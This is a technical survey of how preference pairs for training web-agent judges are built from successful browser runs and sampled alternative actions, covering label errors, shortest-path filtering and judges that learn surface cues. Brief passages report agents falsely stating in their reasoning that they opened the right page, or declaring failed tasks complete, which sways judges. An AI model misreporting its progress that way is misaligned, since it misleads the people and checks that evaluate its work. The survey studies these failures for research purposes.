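# Preference data for web agents from successful runs and sampled alternative actions

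## Web agents, recorded runs and preference pairs

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a web browser. A person writes an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to find a product or change an account setting, and the model issues browser commands one at a time until it completes the task or stops without completing it. Training such a model requires examples of good decisions, and many training methods also require bad ones. Good decisions are fairly easy to collect by having someone complete a task while software logs every command, but the log contains no rejected choices. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, point out that a model which only imitates such logs is not trained to tell the right element of a page from a plausible decoy.

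One easy way to build preference pairs is to take each command in a successful log as the preferred answer, have language models propose other commands for the same page, and label those proposals as rejected. Some of these labels may be wrong, because there is often more than one way to complete a web task.

### What a web agent sees and does

BrowserGym is software that connects language models to a browser. Before each command, it gives the agent the user's instruction, the addresses and titles of the open tabs, the content of the current page, and an error message if the last command failed (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*). The page content comes in several forms. A screenshot shows layout, colours and pictures. The document object model (DOM), the browser's internal representation of the page, leaves out little,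 but its text can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

Much of the work on preference pairs therefore uses a shorter text, the accessibility tree, which is meant mainly for screen readers and similar aids. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the subset of the DOM useful for displaying the page. Each element appears with its role (link, button, text box), text and some properties, and the software puts an identifier in front of it. If the tree contains the line "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent presses that button by issuing `click [1582]`.

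A web agent has only a few basic commands. In BrowserGym, `click` presses an element, `fill` writes text into a field, `scroll` moves the page, `go_back` returns to the previous page, and `send_msg_to_user` delivers an answer. Names differ a little between systems. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark whose tasks involve images, the agent answers with `stop`. Some systems also leave out commands that don't apply at the moment. For example, *WebOperator* (2025) offers `go_back` only when there is a page to go back to.

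Peng and colleagues write an action as an operation, a target element and, where needed, a value such as the text to type. Two actions differ if any of these parts differs, and a program can check that without interpreting the page. The check doesn't show whether the difference matters for the task.

### Runs, policies and rewards

Peng and colleagues write the state at step *t* as $s_t = (I, O_t, H_t, u_t)$, where $I$ is the instruction, $O_t$ the accessibility tree, $H_t$ the history of earlier actions and $u_t$ the current URL. Strictly, this is only what the agent observes. The state of the world also includes things the agent can't see, such as a shop's stock database, so *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) treats web navigation as a partially observable decision process.

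A step is one such state and the action the agent takes in it. A trajectory, or run, is the recorded sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. A demonstration is a successful trajectory recorded from a human. The policy is the model that proposes or chooses the actions.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeded. In WebArena, if the instruction was to place an order, a program checks whether the order now exists. For other tasks, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, or the final URL with a target URL. These checks do not score the steps the agent took.

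A process reward model, by contrast, judges single steps. In mathematics, a model can write eight solutions and a judge can pick the best one afterwards. Kim and colleagues observe that a web agent that makes eight attempts at booking a flight may end up with tickets it cannot refund, so its actions have to be judged before it takes them. In reward-guided search, the policy proposes several actions at each step and the software executes the one that the reward model ranks highest. Judging single steps also helps to locate errors, because a failed run of twenty steps otherwise earns one low score that doesn't show which step went wrong. But a process reward model needs labels for single steps, which outcome checks do not supply. Preference pairs are an attempt to get these labels from runs for which only the outcome is known.

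### A search for a camera

Suppose an agent has to find a Sony camera in an online shop. This example builds on a pair of actions that Kim and colleagues mention, but the page is invented.

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Find a Sony camera in this shop and open its product page. |
| Page (shop's home page, tree shortened) | [423] textbox "Search products"; [424] button "Search"; [431] link "Gift cards"; [440] link "Cameras"; [455] textbox "Email for newsletter" |
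| History | `click('388')`, on the button "Accept cookies" |
| Positive | `fill('423', 'Sony camera')` |
| Negative | `click('431')` |

The positive action comes from a run that found the camera. The agent typed its query into the search box, pressed the search button at the next step and opened a product from the results. A language model given the same instruction, page and history proposed the negative action, a click on "Gift cards". The label only ranks the positive action above the negative one. It does not score them or indicate whether either is correct.

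Another possible negative on this page is `fill('455', 'Sony camera')`, which would type the query into the newsletter box. It and the positive form what Peng and colleagues call a "grounded minimal contrastive pair", meaning that both actions are of the same type and both target elements present on the page. A judge therefore cannot decide between them by noticing that one is a click or that its target does not exist. The actions `click('440')`, which opens the camera department, and `click('423')`, which only puts the cursor in the search box, are more awkward candidates for negatives.

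Published pairs look much the same. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which the agent has to find the submission page of a machine learning conference. The preferred action is a click on "Call for Papers", and the rejected one is a click on "About". Each action comes with a few sentences of the agent's reasoning. Peng and colleagues leave the reasoning out because its style may give a judge cues unrelated to the action.

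One step often yields several preference pairs that share the same positive action. Zhang and colleagues' test set, WebPRMBench, has 1,150 steps, each with one positive and four negative actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses it in the same format. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a model judges correctly. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of steps at which the model ranks the positive action above every negative one. Random ranking would give 50% pairwise accuracy and 20% best-of-N accuracy.

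### From pairs to probabilities

Many methods that learn from pairs start from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each action a hidden score *r* and derives the probability of a preference from the scores:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a^+)}}{e^{r(s,a^+)} + e^{r(s,a^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a^+$ the positive action and $a^-$ the negative action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 2 gives about 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives about 0.98.

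Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the labelled preferences as probable as possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on the same pairs by replacing the score with a quantity computed from the policy's own probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this substitution, which removes the need for a separate reward model.

Some reward models for the web don't use the formula. Peng and colleagues train one that reads both actions at once and writes an explanation, then a verdict of 1 or 2. For both kinds of model, the preference data can't record a tie. If `fill('423', 'Sony camera')` and `click('423')` are equally useful, the correct probability is one half and the correct gap is zero. But training on a pair that labels the click as rejected increases the gap, however large it already is.

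### The assumption behind the labels

Nobody inspects the two actions before labelling them, so the method assumes that the action taken in a successful run is better than a different action proposed for the same state. This requires both that the recorded action was good and that the alternative was worse, and these two claims rest on quite different evidence.

A run's success is some evidence that its actions were good, but weak evidence about any particular one. For example, the agent in the shop might first click "Gift cards", then go back, search and find the camera. The run would pass the outcome check, so every action in it would count as a positive, including the click on "Gift cards". If a model proposed searching straight away instead of that click, its proposal would be labelled as rejected.

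The outcome provides no evidence that the alternative was worse, because nobody executed it. We know only that it differs from the recorded action, which on the web is weak evidence that it is worse. Zhou and colleagues chose to check results instead of comparing action sequences partly because complex tasks have several valid paths, and *WebAgent-R1* (2025) gives the same reason for scoring agents by the final goal alone. In the shop, the link "Cameras" would very probably lead to a Sony camera too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in their own data, filling the search box directly and clicking on it before typing can both be valid. An action labelled as rejected is a false negative if it would have advanced the task about as well as the positive.

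Some training schemes have the same difficulty in a cruder form, because they reward an agent only when its action matches an expert's in type, target and text. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, criticises this dependence on a reference action and uses a process reward model to judge whether an action moves the task forward. A model trained on preference pairs from successful runs is also meant to judge progress, but its labels start from a comparison with the recorded actions.

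A preference label is correct if the alternative is worse than the recorded action, even when the recorded action is itself poor. But we have good reason to believe the alternative is worse only if the recorded action was good. If the recorded action was a mistake from which the run recovered, a competent model's alternative could easily be better. Even when the label is correct, training a policy on a pair with a poor positive does harm, because the policy learns to favour the poor action.

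### From Atari games to web pages

Researchers were automatically labelling demonstrations as preferred before today's web agents existed. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without giving them access to the score. The agents learned from human demonstrations and from an annotator who compared clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments the annotator was a program that used the game's true score. In some experiments, the researchers also paired each clip selected from the agent's initial play with a random clip from the demonstrations, and labelled the demonstration as preferred without asking the annotator. On the fullest schedule, this added 1,000 pairs to the 500 initial annotations.

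These automatic labels raised performance in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where exploration is difficult. They made no significant difference in most of the games, and they lowered performance in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this drop to poor demonstrations, in which the human player did not tunnel behind the wall. So the assumption that the recorded behaviour was good had already failed in one of nine games, even though the player was an expert game tester.

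The automatic pairs only partly resemble web pairs, however. The two clips in each pair came from different moments of play, so the reward model never had to compare two moves in one position. A training term in the same system, which Ibarz and colleagues took from earlier work by Hester and colleagues, is more similar to web pairs. It pushed the estimated value of the expert's move above the values of the other moves in that position by a given margin. The Atari agents had 18 moves, so a program can compare the expert's move with all the others. But a web page may hold hundreds of elements, and the agent can type any text into a field, so somebody has to decide which alternatives to use.

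Researchers were already using clicks on search results to infer users' preferences by 2005 at the latest. Two works of 2025 applied pairs of preferred and rejected actions to web agents. Both took the preferred actions from human demonstrations. For the rejected actions, *WEPO* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used other elements of the same page, while Kim and colleagues sampled actions from several language models and filtered them by rule. The Atari annotators could mark two clips as equally good, but the web pairs have no such label, so an alternative as good as the recorded action must be either left out or labeled as rejected.

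## How a successful run becomes a set of positive labels

Every positive label comes from a run that a person, a program or a model judged successful. Kim and colleagues recorded such runs from people, while Zhang and colleagues took some of theirs from language models. The two sources have different weaknesses.

### Demonstrations by trained annotators

Kim and colleagues recorded demonstrations for the WebPRM Collection, the training data of their reward model Web-Shepherd. They started from the websites in Mind2Web, an older dataset of human demonstrations, and dropped those that blocked automated browsers, for example with a CAPTCHA, which left 50 sites. Annotators then attended a three-hour training session on the recording software, good and bad example runs, and how people and agents browse differently. Each annotator took three or four sites and wrote five easy, ten medium and five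 hard tasks for each site.

The annotators carried out these tasks themselves. In the recording software, they used a button to pick an action type, such as `fill`, and then entered its argument, so the log already had the form of an agent's commands. They could also undo their last action, which presumably kept some mistakes out of the log. For each task, they wrote a small program, in the format of WebArena's checks, to test whether a run had reached the goal.

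Kim and colleagues ran each program on its corresponding run. If the program did not report success, the annotator had to revise it. This check only shows that the program and the run agree. The same person had written the task, performed it and defined success, so someone who misread a page could repeat the mistake in all three. Manual review was more independent. Reviewers went through every run and discarded 15%, including runs they could not reproduce, runs with vague instructions and other poor data.

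This left 851 tasks, of which 244 were easy, 426 medium and 181 hard. If the annotators had filled their quotas, there were 1,000 tasks to begin with, and about 2% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones were lost. Hard tasks took a median of about 20 steps, compared with 5 for easy ones, so more could go wrong. The 851 runs supplied 9,473 positive actions.

### Reasoning written afterwards

Many web agents write a short thought before each action, a pattern known as ReAct. A person who clicks through a website leaves no such text. A positive action without a thought would be easy to tell apart from rejected actions that a language model had explained. Annotators could have written the missing thoughts, but Kim and colleagues say of their test data that the quality of human-written reasoning is hard to ensure. They used Qwen-2.5-VL-72B to write the thoughts instead.

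For each step, this model received the page's address, its accessibility tree, the action, and screenshots from before and after the action. The second screenshot helps because the model has to explain an action it didn't choose. For example, the reason for clicking an unlabelled icon may be unclear without a screenshot of the menu it opens.

But an agent doesn't have that screenshot when it chooses an action. In the camera shop, an explanation of `click('440')` could mention a Sony model that appears only on the next page. A judge trained on such text might learn to favour explanations that predict the result correctly, which an agent can't reliably write in advance. This possible effect hasn't been measured.

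The evidence on whether added reasoning helps an agent is mixed. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had a model add thoughts to recorded runs of OpenAI's computer-use agent, then trained smaller agents with and without them. On WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, adding the thoughts lowered the smaller agent's success rate on a single attempt from 44.8% to 43.3%, but raised the share of tasks it completed at least once in four attempts from 57.2% to 64.2%. He and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but it could also mean that the agent's attempts vary more.

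### Runs by agents

The agent runs in WebPRMBench come from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection built to test automatic judges of success. It contains 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, including WebArena, AssistantBench (research on the open web) and WorkArena (office software). The agents used four older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts on web agents labelled the runs, recording whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making progress. A second annotator labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, and the two annotators agreed about success in 89.3% of cases.

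Zhang and colleagues kept only the successful runs that completed their task in the fewest steps. Annotators then checked that each run made steady progress without redundant actions, and revised any run with a detour to the shortest valid path. Zhang and colleagues also filled in missing reasoning and labeled every remaining action positive.

Each task had at most four runs, and experts passed no more than a third of any agent's runs, so the successful run with the fewest steps must often have been the only one. In those cases, only the annotators' revision removed detours. Because a revised path is new, someone has to execute it before its success counts as observed.

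Agent runs probably supplied at most 443 of the 1,150 positives in WebPRMBench. The other 707 steps come from Mind2Web, which is not among the five benchmarks that Lù and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues' test set also has exactly 707 Mind2Web steps, with positives from human demonstrations. AssistantBench contributes only 30 steps, because the experts judged at most 14.8% of any agent's runs there successful.

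### When the success check is wrong

Most projects can't afford experts, so they use a program or a model to check which runs succeeded. Lù and colleagues compared both kinds of check with the experts' judgments. In the table, precision is the share of the check's passing runs that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passing runs that the check also passed.

| Success check | Precision | Recall |
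|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3, given a summary of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the twelve model judges reached 70% precision. The rules were more precise but missed almost half of the successes. In one task, for example, an agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, and the rule marked the run as a failure because it accepted only the bare name.

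For positive labels, precision matters more than recall, because wrongly passing a run puts bad actions among the positives, while wrongly failing one loses some data. The number of bad actions depends on the run. In one case, the user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge passed the run even though the agent put the right box in the cart and stopped before paying. Stopping there was the mistake, and the earlier steps were probably good positives. Judges also passed runs because the agent wrongly stated in its reasoning that it had opened the right page or applied a filter.

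These precision figures partly reflect how weak the agents were. Experts judged only about a quarter of the runs successful, so a judge had many failures it could mistake for successes. The GPT-4o judge's precision would be about 90% if it kept the same error rates on an agent that completes 60% of its tasks.

Judges have also improved. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes criteria for the task before it receives the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It passes 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 45% for the judge that comes with WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge, another common one. It agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

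The definition of success also varies. Rosset and colleagues fail a run if the agent buys a warranty the user did not ask for. Lù and colleagues record side effects separately, so a run can count as successful despite an unwanted purchase. That purchase could then be labeled positive unless a later review removes it.

### What a correct check leaves open

A study by He and colleagues provides the best evidence on how many steps of a successful run are good. OpenAI's agent attempted 1,326 tasks 16 times each, and GPT-4o judged 13,338 of the runs successful. o4-mini then scored individual steps from 0 to 10. In a set of 97,000 steps from successful runs, 46,000 scored above 5. Training on those steps alone, about half the data, raised the average success rate on ten websites from 29.9% to 39.6%.

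The grader had to think of three alternatives to each action and mark the action down if one of them was strictly better. A harmless scroll would therefore lose points if the answer was already in view, so the grades don't show that half of all positives are errors. The GPT-4o judge that selected the runs had also probably included some that failed.

He and colleagues also scored 100 random steps by hand and agreed with the grader on 73. Most disagreements were over steps that were exploratory but not wrong, which the grader scored lower than they did. Still, they put 48 of the 100 steps in the lower half of the scale, compared with 53 for the grader. If these steps are typical of successful runs, the grader's strictness explains little of the low share.

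Stronger agents still take useless steps. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step agents took on desktop tasks by the subgoal it served. Claude Opus 5, one of the best agents tested, sometimes took more than 50 irrelevant steps in a run that completed every subgoal.

Lucky guesses are harder to spot, because each action may look reasonable. In the camera shop, an agent could open the first search result without reading its title and happen to find a Sony. *WebWatcher* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions by research, addresses this by having GPT-4o check every step of runs that ended in the right answer. It also removes runs with fewer than three tool calls, to discourage shortcuts. This second filter is almost the opposite of keeping the shortest run, which may be short because the agent guessed.

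### Is the shortest path the best one?

The shortest-path rule removes the click on "Gift cards" from the camera search, along with loops and idle scrolling. But we often can't tell which path is shortest until we have seen the pages, and the agent has to choose before then.

Suppose a shop's page has three links that seem equally likely to lead to its return policy, and text further down the page identifies the right one. An agent that guesses needs one action if its first guess is right, three if its second is (a click, a return and another click) and five if only the third is, for an average of three. An agent that scrolls down first always needs two. Scrolling is the better decision, but the shortest valid path is always a single click on the right link. The rule makes that click the positive, and if a model proposes scrolling instead, the scroll becomes a candidate for rejection. Zhang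 and colleagues reject only actions that are clearly invalid or make no progress, but a step that only gathers information can easily be mistaken for one that makes no progress.

The rule also disfavors cautious steps. Checking the cart before paying adds a step and changes nothing when the cart is correct, but the habit may still be worth learning. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, reports that for a system called TerminalLego, runs in which the agent inspects, acts and then verifies gave a stronger training signal than the teacher's success alone.

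Results from He and colleagues suggest that such a strict standard adds little. They trained agents on equal amounts of data but varied the minimum score for a step. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 4 increased success on WebVoyager from 29.7% to 40.2%. With cutoffs between 5 and 8, success stayed between 41.3% and 43.3%. A score of 5 meant a partly correct or suboptimal step, so most of the benefit came from dropping plainly bad steps. These agents learned by imitation, however, and the cutoff might affect training on pairs differently.

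The damage is limited for WebPRMBench because it is a test set. Zhang and colleagues trained their own reward model on Kim and colleagues' demonstrations, to which nobody had applied the rule. But the rule can still affect the scores of every model tested on the benchmark. If a scroll like the one above remains among the negatives, a judge that ranks it higher than the click is marked wrong.

### People or agents as the source

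Agent runs are much cheaper to collect than human demonstrations. *AutoSurfer* (2026) calls the cost of the latter prohibitive and describes a system, FaraGen, that produced 145,000 verified agent runs across 70,000 web domains. Kim and colleagues ended up with 851 runs on 50 sites. But the saving shrinks if people have to check each step. Wang and colleagues needed more than 5,000 person-hours to label the runs for 305 desktop tasks, or about 16 hours per task.

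Human runs can cover tasks that agents still fail, whereas a collection of successful agent runs leans towards what the agents already do well. Human runs can also span many sites. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) collected 36,000 human runs from crowdworkers on about 1,100 domains, nearly as many domains as their main set of agent runs covers.

Gupta and colleagues also compared human and agent runs. For the same instructions, they gathered 2,700 runs from people and 2,700 from an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash, then trained a model on each set. The model trained on agent runs completed 53.0% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 35.4% for the model trained on human runs. On Online-Mind2Web, another benchmark of live websites, the figures were 16.8% and 9.0%. They suggest that people explore more on unfamiliar sites and take detours. The agent also read the accessibility tree,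 which may have made its actions more direct.

Part of the WebVoyager gap may come from the judge, since Gupta and colleagues filter their agent runs with the same judge that scores that benchmark. But Online-Mind2Web uses a different judge, and the agent runs also did better there. The result may not carry over fully to the WebPRM Collection, whose annotators had three hours of training and an undo button. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that human runs make better positives because people are better at using websites.

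Differences in style matter more for preference pairs than for imitation. Gupta and colleagues' crowdworkers scrolled by varying amounts, while their agent always scrolled by one full screen. If people supply the positives and models supply the negatives, a judge can learn to recognise the human action from habits like these without assessing whether the action helps. The judge is less able to use this shortcut when models supply both.

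Before cleaning, agent runs also more closely resemble what a trained agent will meet later. An agent in use makes mistakes and then has to choose its next action on a page that a careful person would not have opened. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) therefore takes correct steps from both failed and successful runs, and keeps a set share of steps in which the agent reflects on an error. He and colleagues leave bad steps in the history that the model reads but do not train it to repeat them. Cutting a run to its shortest path removes these situations. After a mistaken click on "Gift cards", the right action may well be `go_back`, but a run can supply that positive label only if it still contains the mistake.

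## Rejected actions sampled from language models

A successful run supplies only the preferred action in each pair. To get rejected actions, Kim and colleagues prompted language models to propose an action for each recorded page and kept the proposals that differed from the person's action. Nobody has to browse the site again, because the log already contains everything a model needs to propose an action.

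### From a recorded page to a set of negatives

At each step of a run, several models receive the instruction, the page and the history as they stood before the recorded action, and each proposes a next action. A program drops any proposal identical to the recorded action. Rules then remove some proposals that differ from it but would work equally well. If more than five remain, the program picks five at random.

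In the camera search, the recorded action was `fill('423', 'Sony camera')`. Here is what might happen to six invented proposals:

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| `fill('423', 'Sony camera')` | Dropped, identical to the recorded action |
| `click('423')` | Removed by the rules, since clicking the box before typing is harmless |
| `click('431')`, on "Gift cards" | Kept, a different type of action |
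| `click('512')` | Kept, although the page has no element 512 |
| `fill('455', 'Sony camera')` | Kept, and forms a minimal pair |
| `click('440')`, on "Cameras" | Kept, although it would probably work |

Kim and colleagues used several models to propose actions for the WebPRM Collection. They ran Qwen-2.5-VL-7B both with and without screenshots. (Their list names this model twice, and one entry may be a slip for the 72B version, which they used for their test set.) They also used a Qwen-2.5-3B model that they had trained on the human runs, and they used GPT-4o-mini specifically to produce an action that differed from the recorded one.

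They obtained 30,960 rejected actions from 9,473 recorded ones, or about 3.3 per step. They describe the collection as 40,000 preference pairs, but that figure matches the total number of actions, preferred and rejected, and the number of pairs is closer to 31,000. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, lists about 9,460 rows, so each row apparently holds one recorded action with all its rejected alternatives.

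The number of negatives at a step depends partly on how often the models' proposed actions differ from the one the person took. If every model proposes the recorded action, the step yields none. This usefully concentrates the data on steps where agents go wrong, but steps where several actions would work can also yield many negatives.

Using several negatives per positive seems to help. Kim and colleagues trained one judge on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and another on four negatives for each positive. They used each judge to guide GPT-4o-mini on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena. The agent completed 24.9% of the tasks with the first judge, 32.1% with the second, and 23.6% with no judge. The second judge probably also had more training data, so the gain may not come only from training on a wider range of mistakes.

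### Why use several models?

Sampling one model repeatedly is simpler than sampling several, but the proposed actions tend to be similar. *WebOperator* attributes this to using the same context for every sample, and varies the model's input to get more diverse proposals. Using several models should add more variety, because they misread pages in different ways. It also makes it harder for a judge to learn to recognize rejected actions by one model's habits.

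The WebPRM Collection used a fairly narrow mix of samplers, however, since all of them except GPT-4o-mini came from the Qwen 2.5 family. Even models from different families may propose similar types of action. In Kim and colleagues' test set, the rejected actions from GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models had similar distributions of types, with clicks the most common. They take this as a sign that the models fail in similar ways, but it may just reflect how common clicking is in web browsing.

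Zhang and colleagues drew the rejected actions in WebPRMBench from a broader and stronger group of models, including Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they trained their own judge, WebArbiter, on Kim and colleagues' pairs, so it was trained mainly on the mistakes of weaker models and tested on those of stronger ones.

### Realistic mistakes, uncontrolled differences

Sampled negatives are useful mainly because they resemble the actions a judge will rank in use. In Kim and colleagues' reward-guided search, the policy produces 20 outputs at each step, and the judge ranks the five most frequent actions. A link chosen at random from the bottom of a page would rarely be among those five. A link that a model proposes, such as "Gift cards", is one that at least one agent might click. The actions from GPT-4o-mini are less natural, because a model that has to avoid the recorded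 action may propose something it would never choose otherwise.

The disadvantage of sampling is that nobody controls how the two actions in a pair differ. Peng and colleagues examined WebArbiter's training data and found that only 24.19% of its pairs were minimal pairs. In the rest, the rejected action often names an element that doesn't exist or is of a different type from the chosen action, though they do not report how common each problem is.

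Some of these pairs cannot be minimal because their positive is a scroll or a final answer, which has no target element, and the definition requires one. Of the pairs that Peng and colleagues built from the same demonstrations, 16.6% had a positive without a target element. If the sampled data has a similar share, at most about 83% of its pairs could be minimal, which is still far above 24%.

Discarding every pair that isn't minimal would leave about 7,500 pairs, fewer than one per recorded action, if the 24.19% holds for the whole WebPRM Collection. Peng and colleagues reject this option because it would waste most of the money spent on sampling.

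### How a judge can find the positive without understanding the task

Training rewards a judge for correct verdicts, regardless of how it reaches them. If a superficial feature of the text tends to distinguish the positive action from the rejected ones, the judge can learn to use it.

Suppose such a cue identifies the positive in a share $q$ of the pairs, and the judge guesses on the others. Its accuracy is then

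$$q + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

If every non-minimal pair contained a perfectly reliable cue, $q$ would be about 0.76 and the judge would reach 88% accuracy without reading the instruction. The real figure must be lower, because a difference in action type doesn't always reveal which action is the positive. Still, high accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence that a judge understands the task.

The most reliable cue that an action is the rejected one is a target element that doesn't exist. A positive with a target names a real element because a person clicked on it, while a model can copy the wrong identifier from a long accessibility tree. A judge can then reject `click('512')` just because "[512]" appears nowhere on the page. Agents do make this mistake, and executing the action would waste a step, but an ordinary program can catch it first. WebOperator, for example, validates proposed actions before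 executing them. With such a check in place, a judge gains little from learning to spot missing elements.

Judges don't always learn even this easy cue. Zhang and colleagues describe one case in which an agent had to set a user's status on GitLab, a site for software projects. One candidate's reasoning correctly mentioned the "Set status" option, but its action clicked element 6780 instead of 6678. The judge, WebArbiter, listed correct element references among its criteria. It still accepted the wrong identifier and chose this candidate because the candidate's reasoning matched the task well.

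The type of action is a weaker cue. Kim and colleagues report that the rejected actions include a larger share of clicks and a smaller share of scrolls than the recorded ones, though they call the difference slight. When a scroll is compared with a click, the scroll is therefore probably the positive more often than not, and a judge could learn to prefer scrolling regardless of what the page shows. The filter may contribute to this because it accepts any other type of action as a negative when the person scrolled.

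It isn't clear that judges use this cue. In one of the errors Kim and colleagues analyse, their judge gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information, whereas a judge relying on the cue would have favoured the scroll. The cue is also less useful on WebPRMBench, because its positives and negatives have similar shares of each action type.

### The reasoning attached to each action

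The third cue is the wording of the reasoning. WebArbiter receives a short thought with each of the two actions. For the human actions in its training data, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B wrote the thoughts afterwards, using a screenshot of the result. The models that proposed the rejected actions wrote their thoughts beforehand, without seeing a result, because nobody executed those actions.

The model writing the thought for a positive can therefore use the next page, which a model proposing a negative can only predict. The thoughts for positives may also sound more certain, because they explain choices already made. One model wrote all of them, so a judge might recognise its style, though that would be harder if the same model also proposed some of the negatives.

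Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference website shows how hard it is to separate tone from substance. In the thought behind the preferred click, "Call for Papers" "would likely lead" to the submission details, while in the rejected one, "About" "might contain" links to them. The first thought is more confident, but the confidence is justified because "Call for Papers" is the better link.

A judge that relies on such differences can't use them when it guides an agent, because in reward-guided search a single policy writes the thoughts for all the candidates before acting.

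No one has measured how much this leak contributes to a judge's accuracy, but one result from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with it contributing. When they trained a 7B model by reinforcement learning alone, its best-of-N accuracy on Mind2Web steps rose from 39% to 86%. Mind2Web's positives come from people, so the reasoning attached to them was probably also added afterwards. On WebArena, where agents probably wrote most of the positives' reasoning before acting, accuracy fell from 43% to 36%. However, the training pairs came from Mind2Web's websites, so the drop could be due to unfamiliar sites instead.

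*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on judging from a whole run whether an agent had completed its task. The judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screen, and often accepted failed runs in which the agent declared the task complete. This suggests that an agent's wording sways judges in general, but it doesn't measure a leak, because nobody had written the reasoning for successful runs differently from the reasoning for failed ones.

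Peng and colleagues remove the candidates' reasoning, so their judge compares only the two actions, such as `fill('423', 'Sony camera')` and `click('431')`, and has to base its own explanation on the page and the task. They also withhold the reasoning from the larger model that checks the labels and writes the example explanations.

Removing the reasoning closes the leak completely, including any trace of the writer's style. Zhang and colleagues' precaution in WebPRMBench was to cut all reasoning to a fixed length, which removes differences in length but leaves differences in tone and content. Removing the reasoning also loses some information. For example, a bare scroll doesn't show what the agent is looking for. But an action has the same effect on the page whatever the agent was thinking, so the loss is probably small. Peng and colleagues removed the reasoning and changed the negatives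 at the same time, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the removal.

### Do sampled pairs teach only shortcuts?

Peng and colleagues argue that the shortage of minimal pairs pushes judges towards superficial cues. To test whether the shortage matters, they trained the same 3B model on sets of about 10,000 pairs, each with a different share of minimal pairs. They then tested it on the parts of WebPRMBench that don't come from Mind2Web.

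| Training pairs | Minimal pairs | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 72.5% | 37.3% |
| WebArbiter's sampled pairs | 24.2% | 74.2% | 43.5% |
| Intermediate set | 40.0% | 75.5% | 39.0% |
| Intermediate set | 60.0% | 77.9% | 44.5% |
| Peng and colleagues' full method | 74.6% | 80.7% | 51.3% |
| Negatives taken from single pages | 75.6% | 75.5% | 42.0% |

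Pairwise accuracy rises steadily through the first five rows, which supports the argument, but the last row does not support it. Its negatives come from the same page as the positive, without the information from other runs that the full method uses. Its share of minimal pairs is as high as the full method's, yet it barely beats the sampled pairs on pairwise accuracy and does slightly worse on best-of-N. This suggests that the results depend on the choice of wrong element in each negative as well as on the share of minimal pairs.

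Another of their results suggests that the model learns more than shortcuts from sampled pairs. On the test set's minimal pairs, where missing elements and action types don't help, training on WebArbiter's data raised best-of-N accuracy from 45.9% to 66.7%. On the remaining pairs, accuracy stayed at about 51% for every version of the model. If the model had learned mostly shortcuts, we would expect the larger gain on the remaining pairs. The sampled data may therefore be more inefficient than misleading, with about a quarter of the pairs producing much of the improvement.

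### How negatives age

In September 2026, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* still used the WebPRM Collection to train judges that also receive a prediction of each action's outcome. But the collection's rejected actions come from models that were weak agents by current standards. Many of these actions are obvious errors. A stronger policy makes fewer such errors, so a judge trained on the collection will more often have to choose between actions that are closer in quality.

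Sampling new negatives from a stronger model is easy because the pages are on record, but it makes the labels less reliable. Proposals that repeat the recorded action are removed, and as mistakes become rarer, valid alternatives make up more of the remaining proposals unless the filter removes them too. In a hypothetical example, an older model makes 100 proposals, of which 40 repeat the recorded action, 10 are other valid actions and 50 are mistakes. Once the repeats are removed, 10 of the remaining 60 (17%) are false negatives. If a newer model repeats the recorded action 70 times, finds another valid action 20 times and makes 10 mistakes, 20 of the remaining 30 (67%) are false negatives.

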